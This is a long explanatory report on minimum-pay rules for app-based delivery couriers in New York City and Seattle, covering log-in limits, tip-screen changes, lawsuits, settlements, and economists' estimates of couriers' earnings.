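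Uber sorts couriers into tiers by recent trips, acceptance rate and customer ratings, and the tier determines how many hours a courier can reserve. According to a later version of Uber's page, couriers also reserve a starting zone. They must go online there during their reserved time, but can then take deliveries elsewhere. Uber Eats keeps a waitlist for new couriers.

DoorDash also limited the number of couriers online at one time. When it changed payment methods in March, it introduced a rewards program that offered early access to the schedule for couriers who accepted and completed most of their orders, Verdict Foodservice reported. Under both systems, a courier who turns down too many orders may have trouble getting hours the following week. That weakens her freedom to refuse orders, which is one of the main signs that she is an independent contractor.

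The first log-in caps came before platforms had the strongest financial reason for them. No utilization threshold applied until April 2024, so a platform on the Alternative Method paid nothing extra for an idle courier. Uber Eats may have been preparing for the threshold or for a change of method, or trying to keep the higher pay from attracting more couriers than it had orders for.

Couriers protested against lockouts in March 2024. A DCWP spokesperson told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that mass lockouts were not happening, but added that some apps had begun scheduling couriers for shifts. The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a lockout. Khafagy (2024), in *City Data Shows Success of NY Minimum Wage for App Workers*, reported that couriers who had not booked a shift could not log in. This locks out an approved courier who wants to work that evening, even if the app calls it scheduling.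 DCWP pointed out that as many couriers were working each week as before, but that count would still include a courier who used to work 30 hours and could now book only ten.

The companies told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that they had cut couriers' hours to reduce downtime, as the law encouraged. They had some basis for this claim, since Uber Eats and DoorDash had proposed that a platform below 53 percent should stop admitting new couriers until it recovered. DCWP declined to require this, but wrote that apps "may choose to self-impose restrictions on platform access if they wish". The rule therefore allowed the log-in limits that the apps later introduced.

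In its later notice on grocery apps, DCWP acknowledged that the restaurant apps had adapted mainly by offering scheduled shifts and limiting unscheduled access. It argued that couriers had lost only uncompensated time, while their hourly and total pay had risen sharply. This is true of couriers as a group, but a courier who can't get a slot on Friday evening loses paid deliveries to someone who can.

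The TLC objected to lockouts, while DCWP largely welcomed the limits on log-ins. The agencies' pay formulas help explain why. Uber and Lyft could use lockouts to keep the next year's pay floor down for every driver. Under DCWP's Standard Method, keeping some couriers out saves a platform money but doesn't lower the minimum for the others.

The pay floor has applied to grocery apps since January 26, 2026. Instacart and Shipt, the main companies affected, said they would limit log-ins too if they had to pay for on-call time. They claimed that their workers had no on-call time because they pick jobs from an open list instead of waiting for the app to send an offer. DCWP interviewed three Instacart workers, who described waiting 10 to 15 minutes for an acceptable job in slow areas and driving to busy stores without pay. The agency concluded that this was on-call time.

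DCWP gave the grocery companies longer to adjust. Under the Standard Method, they had to pay only for trip time until July 2026, and the 53 percent threshold for the Alternative Method did not apply to them until November. DCWP said the companies needed time to record on-call time properly and "limit excessive on-call time". The delay gave them time to prepare limits on log-ins, although DCWP had added a payment method in 2023 partly to prevent such limits.

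DoorDash also broke the pay rule outright. It rejected couriers' early complaints about pay, and in April 2024 the major apps appeared to be complying, based on the data DCWP had reviewed. After dozens of couriers reported missing or late pay, however, the agency examined detailed payment records and found that DoorDash had paid thousands of couriers nothing for some of their work and thousands more late. In September 2026 DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement, with more than $115 million going to over 260,000 workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). DCWP is now helping to develop software that will let couriers send the agency their trip and pay data directly.

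### Tipping moves to after checkout

Before December 2023, Uber Eats and DoorDash customers in New York City saw a tip screen before they paid. When the pay floor took effect, both apps removed that screen and let customers tip only after paying. They made this change only in New York City. The City (2023) reported that week that DCWP was reviewing the change.

Customers now had to open a separate screen to leave a tip, and couriers could no longer see it before accepting a job.

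Average tips at Uber Eats and DoorDash fell by 75 percent in the week after the change, from $3.66 per delivery to $0.93, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*, published in January 2026. The weekly average had been between $3.66 and $3.71 in the four weeks before the change, and it never exceeded $1.01 in the three weeks after the drop. In the latest data, from the spring of 2025, the average was $0.76, compared with $2.17 on restaurant apps that offered a tip at checkout.

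The timing is strong evidence that the new screens caused most of the drop, and DCWP found that tips held steady on the apps that kept their old screens. Customers could also have tipped less because they knew that couriers now had a pay floor or because fees had gone up, but it is unlikely that so many would have started doing so in the same week.

DCWP estimated that couriers at Uber Eats and DoorDash had lost $554 million in tips by the end of June 2025. The estimate depends on what customers would have tipped if the prompt had stayed in place. Tips in the spring of 2025 were $2.90 per delivery below the old average of $3.66 and $1.41 below the $2.17 average on the other apps. Using the other apps as the baseline would make the loss about half as large, but they may have different customers and smaller orders, so their average isn't a reliable guide to what Uber Eats and DoorDash customers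 would have tipped.

### The companies' reasons

As the pay floor took effect, DoorDash announced that the rule would force it to raise fees in New York and that it was moving the tip option in preparation.

The companies explained the change more fully two years later, when they sued over the city's response. According to DoorDash and Uber's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), they moved the prompt because the pay floor had already made delivery more expensive in New York and because customers everywhere were tired of being asked for tips. They feared customers would otherwise order less, or less often. They also wanted to present tips as a reward for good service, which customers can judge only after the food arrives.

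The companies moved the tip prompt in New York City in the week the pay floor began, so both the place and the date are consistent with a response to the floor's cost. Weariness with tipping can't explain the change by itself, because the surveys the companies cited were of Americans in general.

Tips go to couriers, so a platform benefits only indirectly when customers tip less. Customers care about the total at checkout, and leaving out the tip lets a platform charge higher fees before the order looks too expensive. Across all the restaurant apps, consumer fees rose by $2.06 per delivery between the summer of 2023 and the spring of 2025, less than the $2.73 drop in tips at Uber Eats and DoorDash in a single week. The platforms could therefore collect more from customers to cover couriers' pay without making the average delivery more expensive once tips are included.

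Uber and DoorDash disputed that they had taken anything from couriers and denied a council member's accusation that they had moved the tip prompt in retaliation. The City Council had told DCWP to leave tips out of the minimum rate, and the agency had called tips an unreliable source of income. DCWP had also predicted that apps might discourage tipping to keep customers' costs down. Moving the prompt broke no rule at the time, since the pay rule covered only what platforms themselves paid.

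### The tipping laws and the lawsuit

The council member, Shaun Abreu, sponsored a bill in April 2024 to bring the prompt back. It took 16 months to pass and another five to take effect. Under Local Laws 107 and 108 of 2025, an app must give customers a clear and conspicuous chance to tip before or as they place the order. The choices must include a tip of at least 10 percent of the purchase price. Customers must also be able to enter their own amount, and they can still choose not to tip.

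DoorDash and Uber sued in federal court on December 11, 2025, six weeks before the laws took effect. They argued that the city was violating the First Amendment by forcing them to promote its view of tipping. American courts are much stricter with laws that compel someone to express an opinion than with laws on commercial speech, such as advertising. The companies said the prompt was not commercial speech because the tips went to couriers and the companies had no economic interest in asking for them. They added that the city could raise couriers' minimum pay if it wanted them to earn more.

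Judge George Daniels refused to block the laws on January 23, 2026. He ruled that the prompt was commercial speech because it appeared only at checkout and was inseparable from buying the meal. According to SDNY Blog, which quotes his reasoning, the companies had conceded that they removed the prompt partly because of their economic interests, so they could hardly argue that putting it back had nothing to do with those interests.

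The companies also said the prompt would damage their relationship with customers. Daniels was skeptical because, as Courthouse News reported, they still showed customers ordering outside New York a prompt that would satisfy the laws. They also showed it in the city when a restaurant used its own couriers.

Uber and DoorDash appealed the same day. On January 28, a judge of the Second Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for New York, refused to suspend the laws while three judges considered the companies' request to pause them during the appeal. The court denied that request in April, according to Morse (2026), in *Uber, DoorDash Can't Pause NYC Tip Prompt Laws On Appeal*. In August, Daniels dismissed all of the lawsuit except the compelled-speech claim, as Mealey's *Dismissal Mostly Granted In DoorDash, Uber And New York City Tipping Law* (2026) reported.

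### Lower default tips in 2026

The tip prompt returned to checkout on January 26, 2026. The average tip across the restaurant apps rose from $1.18 per delivery in the four weeks before that date to $2.29 in the four weeks after, according to *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026), published that July by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP estimated that couriers had received an extra $104 million in tips by late July.

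Insurance Journal's *Doordash, Uber Fail to Stop NYC Law Requiring 10% Tip Prompt* (2026) reported that DoorDash had predicted an immediate drop in orders. DCWP found no noticeable effect on demand. Customers were placing about 3.3 million orders a week, roughly as many as in the spring of 2025. The prompt may still have slowed the companies' growth, but the immediate drop DoorDash predicted did not happen.

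Tips recovered only partially. In January, DCWP projected an extra $390 million a year in tips if the apps used the same tipping options in New York as elsewhere, but by July it expected $184 million.

DCWP blamed the design of the new screens. It found that Uber Eats and DoorDash had at times set the default tip below 10 percent in New York while using higher defaults elsewhere. The companies had restored the prompt as required, and the low defaults were probably legal because the laws require an option of at least 10 percent but don't require it to be the default.

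The default probably accounts for only part of the shortfall. DCWP didn't report how often the companies used the lower defaults or how much customers tipped when they saw them. New Yorkers were also paying higher fees than in 2023, and two years without a prompt may have changed their tipping habits. The old average of $3.66 was for Uber Eats and DoorDash alone, while the $2.29 covers all the restaurant apps, including some where tips were already lower.

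## What New York City delivery workers earned after the apps adapted

A year after New York City's pay floor began, food delivery couriers earned about twice as much per hour logged in as before. Their combined weekly earnings rose much less, by 5 to 32 percent depending on the starting point, mostly because the apps reduced waiting time by limiting log-ins.

### The city's data

Delivery apps must send the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) monthly data on their workers, customers and restaurants. The table combines two of DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* reports, for April to June 2024 and October to December 2024. Each compares its quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The figures cover DoorDash, Uber Eats, Grubhub and two smaller apps, FanTuan and HungryPanda.

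| | Q2 2023 | Q2 2024 | Change | Q4 2023 | Q4 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per logged-in hour | $10.62 | $22.48 | +112% | $12.12 | $22.28 | +84% |
| of which platform pay | $5.25 | $19.88 | +279% | $7.43 | $19.78 | +166% |
| of which tips | $5.37 | $2.60 | −52% | $4.69 | $2.50 | −47% |
| Total weekly earnings | $19.2m | $25.3m | +32% | $22.8m | $23.9m | +5% |
| Weekly trip hours | 779,000 | 834,000 | +7% | 861,000 | 888,000 | +3% |
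| Weekly on-call hours | 1,030,000 | 291,000 | −72% | 1,017,000 | 186,000 | −82% |
| Recorded workers | 107,000 | 85,000 | −21% | 109,000 | 70,000 | −35% |
| Weekly deliveries | 2.52m | 2.64m | +5% | 2.67m | 2.72m | +2% |
| Customer fees per delivery | $4.87 | $7.79 | +60% | $5.54 | $7.55 | +36% |

The two comparisons differ partly because they use different baselines. Enforcement began on December 4, 2023, so about four of the thirteen weeks in the last quarter of 2023 already had higher pay and lower tips. The spring of 2023 is a better baseline because it ended before the rule took effect. The size of the increase also depends on whether tips are counted. Between the two springs, platform pay per hour almost quadrupled, but couriers' earnings with tips only doubled.

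Hourly earnings have since risen further. Harger (2026), in *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup*, used quarterly tables from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) through the second quarter of 2025, when couriers earned $24.03 an hour, including $2.99 in tips. In July 2026, DCWP put hourly earnings at $27.32, up from $10.48 when enforcement began. DCWP didn't say what period either number covers, but $10.48 is close to the average for spring 2023, so it probably predates the rule. Most of the increase since 2025 probably comes from the return of the tip prompt to checkout and a higher minimum rate. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

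### More money or less waiting?

Average hourly earnings can rise because couriers earn more money or because they log fewer hours. Dividing total earnings by trip hours removes the effect of waiting. Couriers earned about $26.50 per trip hour in late 2023 and $26.90 in late 2024, an increase of less than 2 percent. Between the two springs, the figure rose from $24.65 to $30.34, or 23 percent. In both comparisons, most of the increase in earnings per logged-in hour came from less waiting.

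Waiting less helps a courier who has something else to do with the time, but it doesn't raise her income.

Limits on log-ins also reduced what the platforms had to pay. In late 2024 they paid an average of $19.78 per logged-in hour, 22 cents above the legal minimum of $19.56. When hourly pay is that close to the minimum, total pay depends almost entirely on how many hours couriers can log. Between the spring and the end of 2024, on-call time fell by another 105,000 hours a week. Weekly platform pay fell from $22.4 million to $21.2 million, even though couriers made 80,000 more deliveries a week.

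Under the Alternative Method, which pays only for trip time but at a higher rate, the platforms would have paid about $29 million for the 888,000 trip hours worked each week in late 2024. They paid almost $8 million less. The comparison holds only if customers would have ordered as much had labor cost more, which is uncertain.

DCWP credits the pay floor with more than $2 billion in additional pay since it began. City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (2026) describes the same sum as additional earnings, but that overstates the gain because couriers lost hundreds of millions of dollars in tips over the same period.

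### Why the worker counts mislead

DCWP's unrounded figures show that the number of recorded workers fell by about 38,000 between late 2023 and late 2024. The data count a courier once for each app she uses, so the drop doesn't mean that 38,000 people lost their work. Suppose 60,000 people deliver in a given week and 48,000 of them use two apps. The recorded total is 108,000. If 38,000 of those people drop their second app, the total falls to 70,000, although all 60,000 are still working.

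DCWP expected the pay floor to reduce multi-apping. Couriers who have to book shifts and accept most offers will find it hard to work for two apps at once, and those who get steady paid hours have less need to. The agency warns readers not to use its counts to work out how many people gained or lost work. The number of workers who made at least one trip, which fell from 78,000 to 60,000, can't be used for this either.

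Hours are also double counted when couriers work on more than one app at once. In late 2021, couriers' real hours were about 85 percent of recorded hours. If that was still true in late 2023, they were earning about $14.30 an hour, not $12.12. If couriers had then stopped using more than one app at once by late 2024, the increase in their hourly earnings would be 56 percent, not 84 percent.

Average weekly earnings can overstate workers' gains because a courier who works on two apps is counted twice. The average rose from $209 to $340 per recorded worker, but a courier who used to make $209 on each of two apps and now makes $340 on one has lost $78 a week. Total weekly earnings are more reliable because each dollar is counted only once.

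All of these comparisons are over time, and none uses a similar city that had no pay floor to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Harger lists the end of the pandemic, changes in immigration enforcement and a tighter market for low-wage labor as other possible causes of the changes. Demand for delivery was also growing. The size and timing of the jump in platform pay leave little doubt that the rule caused most of it, but its effect on total earnings and the number of people working is much less certain.

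### Who gained and who lost

Couriers who could get enough hours gained the most. In Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Shows Promise … For Some, Data Shows*, an article on the first results from 2024, two full-time couriers said they were earning more despite lower tips and slightly fewer hours, and felt less rushed because the apps now paid them for their time.

Part-time couriers often did worse. Gustavo Ajche, a roofer who helped found the worker group Los Deliveristas Unidos, told Streetsblog NYC that he could no longer open an app after his day job and start delivering. Another part-time courier had been trying for a year to get full-time hours. Ajche still considered the pay floor an improvement because couriers no longer had to rely on tips for most of their income.

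Couriers made more deliveries per hour because they waited less between them. In DCWP's data, trip time per delivery was about 19 minutes in late 2023 and nearly 20 minutes a year later. This suggests that the apps were not pushing couriers to deliver faster, although some couriers felt that they were and Streetsblog NYC took the rise in deliveries per hour as a sign of it. Couriers could still have been riding faster without lowering the average trip time, for instance if trips became longer or restaurants slower.

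Uber called the rule a "job killer" in 2024, citing a drop of 12,000 delivery workers in the city's data. Those data double-count people who work for several apps. Los Deliveristas Unidos blamed the platforms and saw the lockouts and tip changes as retaliation. Parrott, the economist who helped design the city's ride-hailing pay formula, had also advised DCWP on this rule. He argued that the companies should have matched the number of couriers to the number of orders all along.

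Harger agrees that hourly earnings rose a lot, but thinks the city has paid too little attention to the people left out of the work. Her employer, the Chamber of Progress, is a technology industry coalition whose corporate partners, it says, have no vote or veto over its positions. Her paper doesn't name those partners. She argues that the market raised earnings per worker mainly by limiting the number of couriers, and that this created insiders who earn well and outsiders who can't get in. As evidence, she cites an Uber Eats waitlist that at one point had more than 27,000 people.

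The fall in on-call time supports Harger's view that the log-in limits drove much of the rise in hourly earnings. The waitlist is weaker evidence of lost work, because some of the people on it may never have delivered before and others may have been working for DoorDash. Harger writes that the total volume of delivery work did not grow dramatically, but her own figures show weekly deliveries up 30 percent from early 2022 to the spring of 2025. She bases her suggestion that women may lose more from reduced flexibility on national and international research, not on data about New York's couriers.

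According to Harger, Parrott's own June 2025 study of the rule also found higher earnings per delivery, higher weekly earnings for active workers and fewer people making deliveries. The two economists mainly disagree about how much the drop in the number of people working matters. Parrott advised the city and Harger works for an industry group, so neither is independent. To settle the question, a researcher would need to follow individual couriers across all the apps, including those who stopped working.

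### Who paid for the higher wages

Between spring 2023 and spring 2024, the fees customers paid rose by $2.92 per delivery and their tips fell by $2.76, so the two together rose by only 16 cents. The average order, including food and taxes, rose from $38.40 to $40.00.

The weekly totals in DCWP's data show how the money moved:

- platform pay to couriers rose by $12.9 million;
- fees from customers rose by $8.3 million;
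- fees from restaurants rose by $1.9 million;
- tips fell by $6.8 million.

The additional fees covered about four fifths of the additional pay, though the apps would have collected some of that money anyway because orders grew. Lower tips offset just over half of couriers' gain in pay, leaving them with $6.1 million more a week.

Uber had warned in court filings that passing on the full cost of the rule would more than double average customer fees. Fees rose 60 percent in the year to spring 2024, then fell to $6.98 per delivery by spring 2025, as Harger reports. Lower waiting costs and the growth in orders probably helped the platforms keep fees down. When the city extended the pay floor to grocery apps in January 2026, Instacart added a $5.99 regulatory fee to each order.

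Customers were placing 700,000 more orders a week in 2026 than in December 2023, though orders might have grown faster without the higher fees.

### DoorDash's unpaid time

The rules at the time allowed log-in limits and the new tip screens. But DoorDash's $131.5 million settlement in September 2026 concerned work the company had not paid for properly. This underpayment hardly showed in the city's averages, since platform pay per hour across the industry was slightly above the minimum in late 2024.

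The largest part of the settlement, more than $83 million, resolves a dispute over on-call time, according to Claims Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $132 Million in NYC Over Missing Wages* (2026). DoorDash and DCWP disagreed about couriers who waited outside the city, in New Jersey or on Long Island, while they were available for orders inside it. DCWP defines on-call time as time when a courier can receive offers with a pickup or drop-off in New York City. The city had the stronger argument because that definition doesn't depend on where the courier waits, but no court ruled on the question. DoorDash still disputes the calculation but has agreed to use the city's method from now on, according to Novaknown's *DoorDash Counted the Delivery, Not All the Work. NYC Sent the Bill* (2026).

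Another $12.3 million is for missing and late payments to about 209,000 couriers. DoorDash said the average missing payment was $7.70 and 65 percent of the affected couriers had lost $1 or less. Each will get at least $10. The median payment, including the on-call money, is about $48, but some couriers lost far more. Under the city's terms, a courier who was never paid $1,000 she had earned will get $3,000.

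DoorDash admitted that it had "screwed up" but said the mistakes "weren't intentional", according to ABC News' *DoorDash to pay $131M for underpaying delivery workers in New York City* (2026). It blamed technical bugs and complicated deliveries, such as trips that crossed the city boundary, had several stops or ended in a cancellation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani rejected the claim that the underpayment was accidental. Terri Gerstein, a former state labor enforcement lawyer, was also skeptical in Talking Points Memo's *What’s Missing From Coverage of the Massive DoorDash Worker Settlement* (2026), citing the company's technical skill and a public warning that the city had sent it by name in January 2026.

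DoorDash's explanation is plausible for the small missing payments, since a company gains little by deliberately withholding a dollar. It doesn't explain the on-call time, which DoorDash excluded because it read the rule differently. The settlement covers April 2022 to June 2026, and the city's warning came late in that period. The warning is therefore little help in understanding why the errors began, though it makes DoorDash's conduct in the following months harder to excuse.

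The settlement also bars DoorDash from offering a courier a delivery in New York City unless its software is recording her time as on-call or trip time that counts towards the minimum. The company must send DCWP pay data every month for three years. The NYC Mayor's Office named the Workers Justice Project and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory as partners on the city's data-sharing software for couriers. DCWP could then compare couriers' own records with the company's.

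### Smaller apps and Motoclick

Other apps also broke the pay rule. In January 2026, Uber Eats agreed to pay $3.15 million to more than 48,000 couriers for underpaying them on canceled trips between December 2023 and September 2024, BK Reader reported. The city considered Uber Eats "mostly compliant", and Uber said it fixed the problem as soon as DCWP pointed it out. HungryPanda ignored the pay floor altogether for its first five weeks and owed couriers more than $1 million, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026).

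The city's case against Motoclick, which supplies couriers to restaurants for orders placed through other apps, is more serious. In January 2026 the city sued the company and its chief executive, Juan Pablo Salinas Salek. It accused Motoclick of ignoring the pay floor, charging couriers $10 for canceled orders, and deducting the full cost of refunded meals from their pay (City of New York, 2026). According to the city, Motoclick sometimes claimed that couriers owed it money.

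Much of the evidence came from Motoclick's own reports to DCWP, which showed pay as low as $1.82 an hour in April 2026 and between $3.67 and $4.67 in May, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). The legal minimum was $22.13. In June the city asked a federal court to shut the company down.

At a hearing in July, Motoclick's lawyers admitted that it did not pay for on-call time. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that they also said 90 percent of its business was "overflow" from the big apps, and named Uber Eats and DoorDash. Motoclick gets these orders through a third-party marketplace. This arrangement could weaken the pay floor even if the big apps pay their own couriers correctly. An app that limits log-ins will sometimes have more orders than couriers, and it can pass the extra orders to a company that doesn't pay for on-call time. There is no evidence that Uber Eats or DoorDash used Motoclick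 for that purpose or knew what it paid. DCWP plans to set new minimum pay requirements in 2027 for all contracted delivery workers in the city.

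## Seattle's pay floor per delivery, and the fees and longer waits that followed

Seattle's pay floor applies to each delivery and doesn't require platforms to pay couriers for time spent waiting between deliveries. It took effect on January 13, 2024, about six weeks after New York City began enforcing its floor for food couriers. Seattle's law also lets couriers log in whenever they want, so platforms could not limit log-ins as they did in New York. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart added fees of about $5 to each order, and two of them stopped customers from tipping at checkout. Economists and the city still disagree about whether couriers earned more as a result.

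### How the floor works

Seattle City Council's *An Ordinance relating to app-based worker labor standards* (2022) passed by nine votes to none. For each offer a courier accepts, the platform must pay the greater of two amounts:

- $5; or
- $0.44 per minute plus $0.74 per mile.

These are the 2024 rates. The 2026 rates are $5.34, $0.47 and $0.80, according to *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance*, a guide from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, which enforces the law. The per-minute and per-mile rates apply only to trip time, which the ordinance calls "engaged time". Tips and bonuses don't count towards the minimum.

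For a 20-minute, 3-mile delivery, the formula gives $8.80 for time and $2.22 for distance, so the platform owes $11.02. The $5 minimum applies only to very short trips. A 6-minute, 1-mile delivery comes to $3.38 under the formula, so the courier gets $5. An and colleagues found that few payments clustered at $5 after the law began, so the formula usually sets the pay.

The minute rate equals $26.40 an hour, compared with a 2024 minimum wage of $19.97 for large employers. The city set the rate higher to make up for unpaid waiting and for expenses such as phones and payroll taxes, which the ordinance puts at 12 percent. After those expenses, a courier would have to spend about 85 percent of her logged-in time on trips to average the minimum wage from the minute rate (19.97 × 1.12 ÷ 26.40). If she spent 60 percent of it on trips, the share assumed in New York's rule for couriers, Seattle's minute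 rate would give her only $14.14 per logged-in hour after expenses.

The floor covers the whole trip if it starts in Seattle, but only the part inside the city if it starts elsewhere. Instacart stopped taking orders that crossed the city line. In September 2026 it agreed to pay nearly $150,000 to settle alleged violations, after the city learned that it did not pay the minimum on orders from two Seattle restaurants near the border with Shoreline (KIRO 7, *Instacart pays $150K to settle Seattle app-based worker pay violations*, 2026). A month earlier, Uber Eats had agreed to a larger settlement over missed payments, including some for canceled orders (KIRO 7, *Uber Eats to pay $4.4M to more than 14,000 workers*, 2026). Both settlements concerned possible violations of the law, which allowed the fees and tip screens.

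### Bundled orders and open log-ins

According to the National Law Review, the ordinance defines an offer as "one or more" orders that the app presents together, so a bundle counts as a single offer. If a courier accepts a second offer from the same company during a trip, the overlapping minutes and miles also count only once.

Suppose two orders would each take 20 minutes and 3 miles. The minimum pay for delivering them separately is $22.04. If one courier can deliver both in 28 minutes and 4 miles, the minimum falls to $15.28, so the platform saves $6.76. The overlap rule applies only within one company, so a courier carrying orders for two platforms at once can collect the minimum from both for the same minutes.

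Bundling fell, even though platforms now had a reason to bundle more orders. Before the law, about a third of the deliveries by Seattle's busiest couriers were part of a bundle. An and colleagues found that this share dropped by 6 percentage points relative to the rest of Washington State. The most likely reason is that there were fewer orders to combine and more idle couriers to take them one at a time. Average trip time fell by less than a minute.

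The law changed who received offers more than how the platforms combined them. It bars platforms from limiting couriers' access, except for health and safety reasons, and from penalizing them for refusing offers. DoorDash announced in *How We're Responding to Seattle's New Delivery Laws* (2024) that it was ending its Priority Access program in the city, which had given highly rated couriers priority for better-paying offers. It also warned that waits would get longer because anyone could start work at any time. Because the floor requires no pay for on-call time, extra couriers did not increase what the platforms owed.

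### Five-dollar fees and later tips

The table lists the main changes DoorDash, Uber and Instacart made when the law took effect, based on the companies' announcements and reporting by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

| Company | New flat fee per order | Tipping | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | $4.99 "regulatory response fee" | lower suggested tips at checkout | no priority for highly rated couriers |
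| Uber | $5 "local operating fee" | only after delivery | closed its same-day package service in the city |
| Instacart | about $5 | only after delivery | no extra pay for heavy orders or busy hours |

A GeekWire reporter compared the same $44.90 Uber Eats order in September 2023 and January 2024. Service and delivery fees rose from $8.47 to $18.27. The new flat fee accounted for only about half of the increase, and Uber's ordinary service fee seemed to have gone up too.

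Uber said that removing the checkout tip would reduce "tip-baiting", in which a customer offers a large tip to attract a courier and then cancels it after the delivery. Tip-baiting is a problem for couriers, but it doesn't explain why Uber made the change in Seattle that week. An and colleagues found that Uber Eats customers in Spokane, on the other side of the state, could still tip at checkout.

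Tips fell on every major app in Seattle, with larger drops on Uber Eats and Instacart. Grubhub's *The Impact of “PayUp”* reports a 26 percent fall even though Grubhub kept its tip prompt at checkout. The company attributed the fall partly to customers knowing that couriers now earned more. The new tip screens therefore probably caused only part of the drop in tips.

### Covering costs or putting pressure on the council?

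The companies said the fees covered the cost of the law, and the pay data support the size of the fee. An and colleagues found that average base pay for a Seattle delivery rose from $5.37 to $12.52, and a $5 fee covers about 70 percent of that $7.15 increase. The director of the Office of Labor Standards replied that the law did not require higher prices and that companies could adjust their commissions instead. Food On Demand's *Seattle Named Most Expensive Delivery Market as DoorDash Raises Fees* reported that some people thought DoorDash could absorb the cost because it had $3 billion in quarterly revenue, though companywide revenue is poor evidence of whether it makes money in Seattle.

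The fee's label is harder to explain by cost, because a company can recover its costs through an ordinary service fee without blaming a regulation at checkout. The GeekWire reporter thought Uber was clearly "sending a message" to the city. An and colleagues raise a similar possibility about tips, that platforms may have removed the checkout prompt to make couriers oppose the law, even if this didn't increase profits in the short run. If so, tips might recover once the companies accept that the law is permanent.

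In 2024 the Seattle council considered a bill that would have guaranteed couriers $19.97 per hour of trip time before mileage, down from $26.40. DoorDash promised in *Seattle Council’s Inaction is Devastating to Seattle Businesses, Dashers and Consumers* (2024) to remove its $4.99 fee if the bill passed.

The lower time rate would have saved DoorDash $2.14 on a 20-minute delivery, less than half the fee it offered to give up. The bill may have cut other costs too, and cheaper delivery would have brought back some orders. Still, the size of the concession suggests that DoorDash was using the fee partly as leverage.

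The bill stalled without a vote. On August 1, 2024, DoorDash began charging another $1.99 on some long-distance orders and set a $1.99 minimum service fee for subscribers. In *An Update on Operations in the Seattle Market* (2024), DoorDash said it had delayed these charges while the council debated and was still losing money in the city. It raised fees again in July 2025, also citing a new city law on deactivating couriers, according to Fox Business' *DoorDash hits Seattle with increased service fees, blames new city regulations*.

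In February 2026, DoorDash asked the city's new mayor and council to reconsider the law, but the pay floor remains in force. That November, a restaurant owner who had spent years asking the city to change its delivery laws started his own delivery service (Donovan, 2026, *Fed up with delivery costs, Seattle restaurant owner starts his own service*).

### What happened to the busiest couriers

An and colleagues used data from Gridwise, an app that gig workers link to their delivery and ride-hailing accounts to track their earnings. The data cover 2.8 million tasks by 5,930 workers in Washington State from August 2023 to July 2024. The data track the same worker across several apps, unlike a single platform's records.

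The main comparison is between 377 couriers who worked mostly in Seattle before the law and 908 who worked outside King County, which contains Seattle. All had been making more than about 20 deliveries a month. For each outcome, the economists subtracted the change among the outside couriers from the change among the Seattle couriers. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole state, such as the season. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, which makes the comparison more credible.

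| Seattle's busiest couriers | Average before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, with bonuses and adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −16 |
| Deliveries per logged-in hour | 1.98 | −0.34 |
| Utilization rate | 76% | −11 points |
| Wait between deliveries | 6.9 minutes | +5.4 minutes |
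| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | +$28 (not statistically significant) |

The floor raised these couriers' base pay by less than the $7.15 rise for Seattle deliveries because they did about half of their work in the rest of King County, where no floor applied. Lower tips offset more than a third of their increase in base pay.

A chart in NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026), a summary of the study, shows that the couriers' earnings rose by roughly $175 in the first month, before orders became scarce. From the second month, those still working made about a quarter fewer deliveries, and the gain in monthly earnings disappeared. The couriers were no more likely to quit delivery work than couriers elsewhere, and any extra income from ride-hailing was negligible.

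The study found no clear drop in couriers' working hours, and they drove about 0.3 miles farther between deliveries on Uber Eats and Grubhub. They apparently spent some of the extra unpaid time driving back to busy areas, at their own expense.

The estimate for monthly earnings is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a loss of about $83 to a gain of about $139. "No gain" is too strong a description of hourly pay. Multiplying the study's averages for pay per delivery and deliveries per hour suggests that earnings per logged-in hour rose by about 11 percent, from $20.53 to $22.85, before the cost of the extra driving. This calculation is rough, partly because the economists had to estimate logged-in time for every app except DoorDash.

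Couriers who had worked only occasionally before the law got a similar raise per delivery and made about as many deliveries as before. Their monthly earnings rose by an estimated $23 from an average of $63, but the increase could be due to chance. If it was real, many occasional couriers each gained a little.

### How free entry can cancel a raise

An and colleagues explain their results with a model in which anyone can start working as a courier and customers order less when couriers' pay rises. Suppose 100 couriers share 200 deliveries an hour and each delivery pays $10 with tips, so couriers average $20 an hour, the same as in similar jobs. The law then raises the pay per delivery, including tips, to $13.

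| Step | Couriers | Deliveries per hour | Deliveries per courier | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | $20.00 |
| Pay rises to $13 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | $26.00 |
| Customers order 10% less | 100 | 180 | 1.80 | $23.40 |
| 17 new couriers join | 117 | 180 | 1.54 | $20.00 |

Customers' money is now spread across 17 more couriers, but the original 100 earn no more than before and wait longer between deliveries. Log-in limits like New York's could have kept their pay closer to $23.40.

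The model also gives a general formula. For a small increase in pay per delivery,

percentage change in hourly earnings = percentage change in pay per delivery × (1 + *d*) ÷ (1 + *s*)

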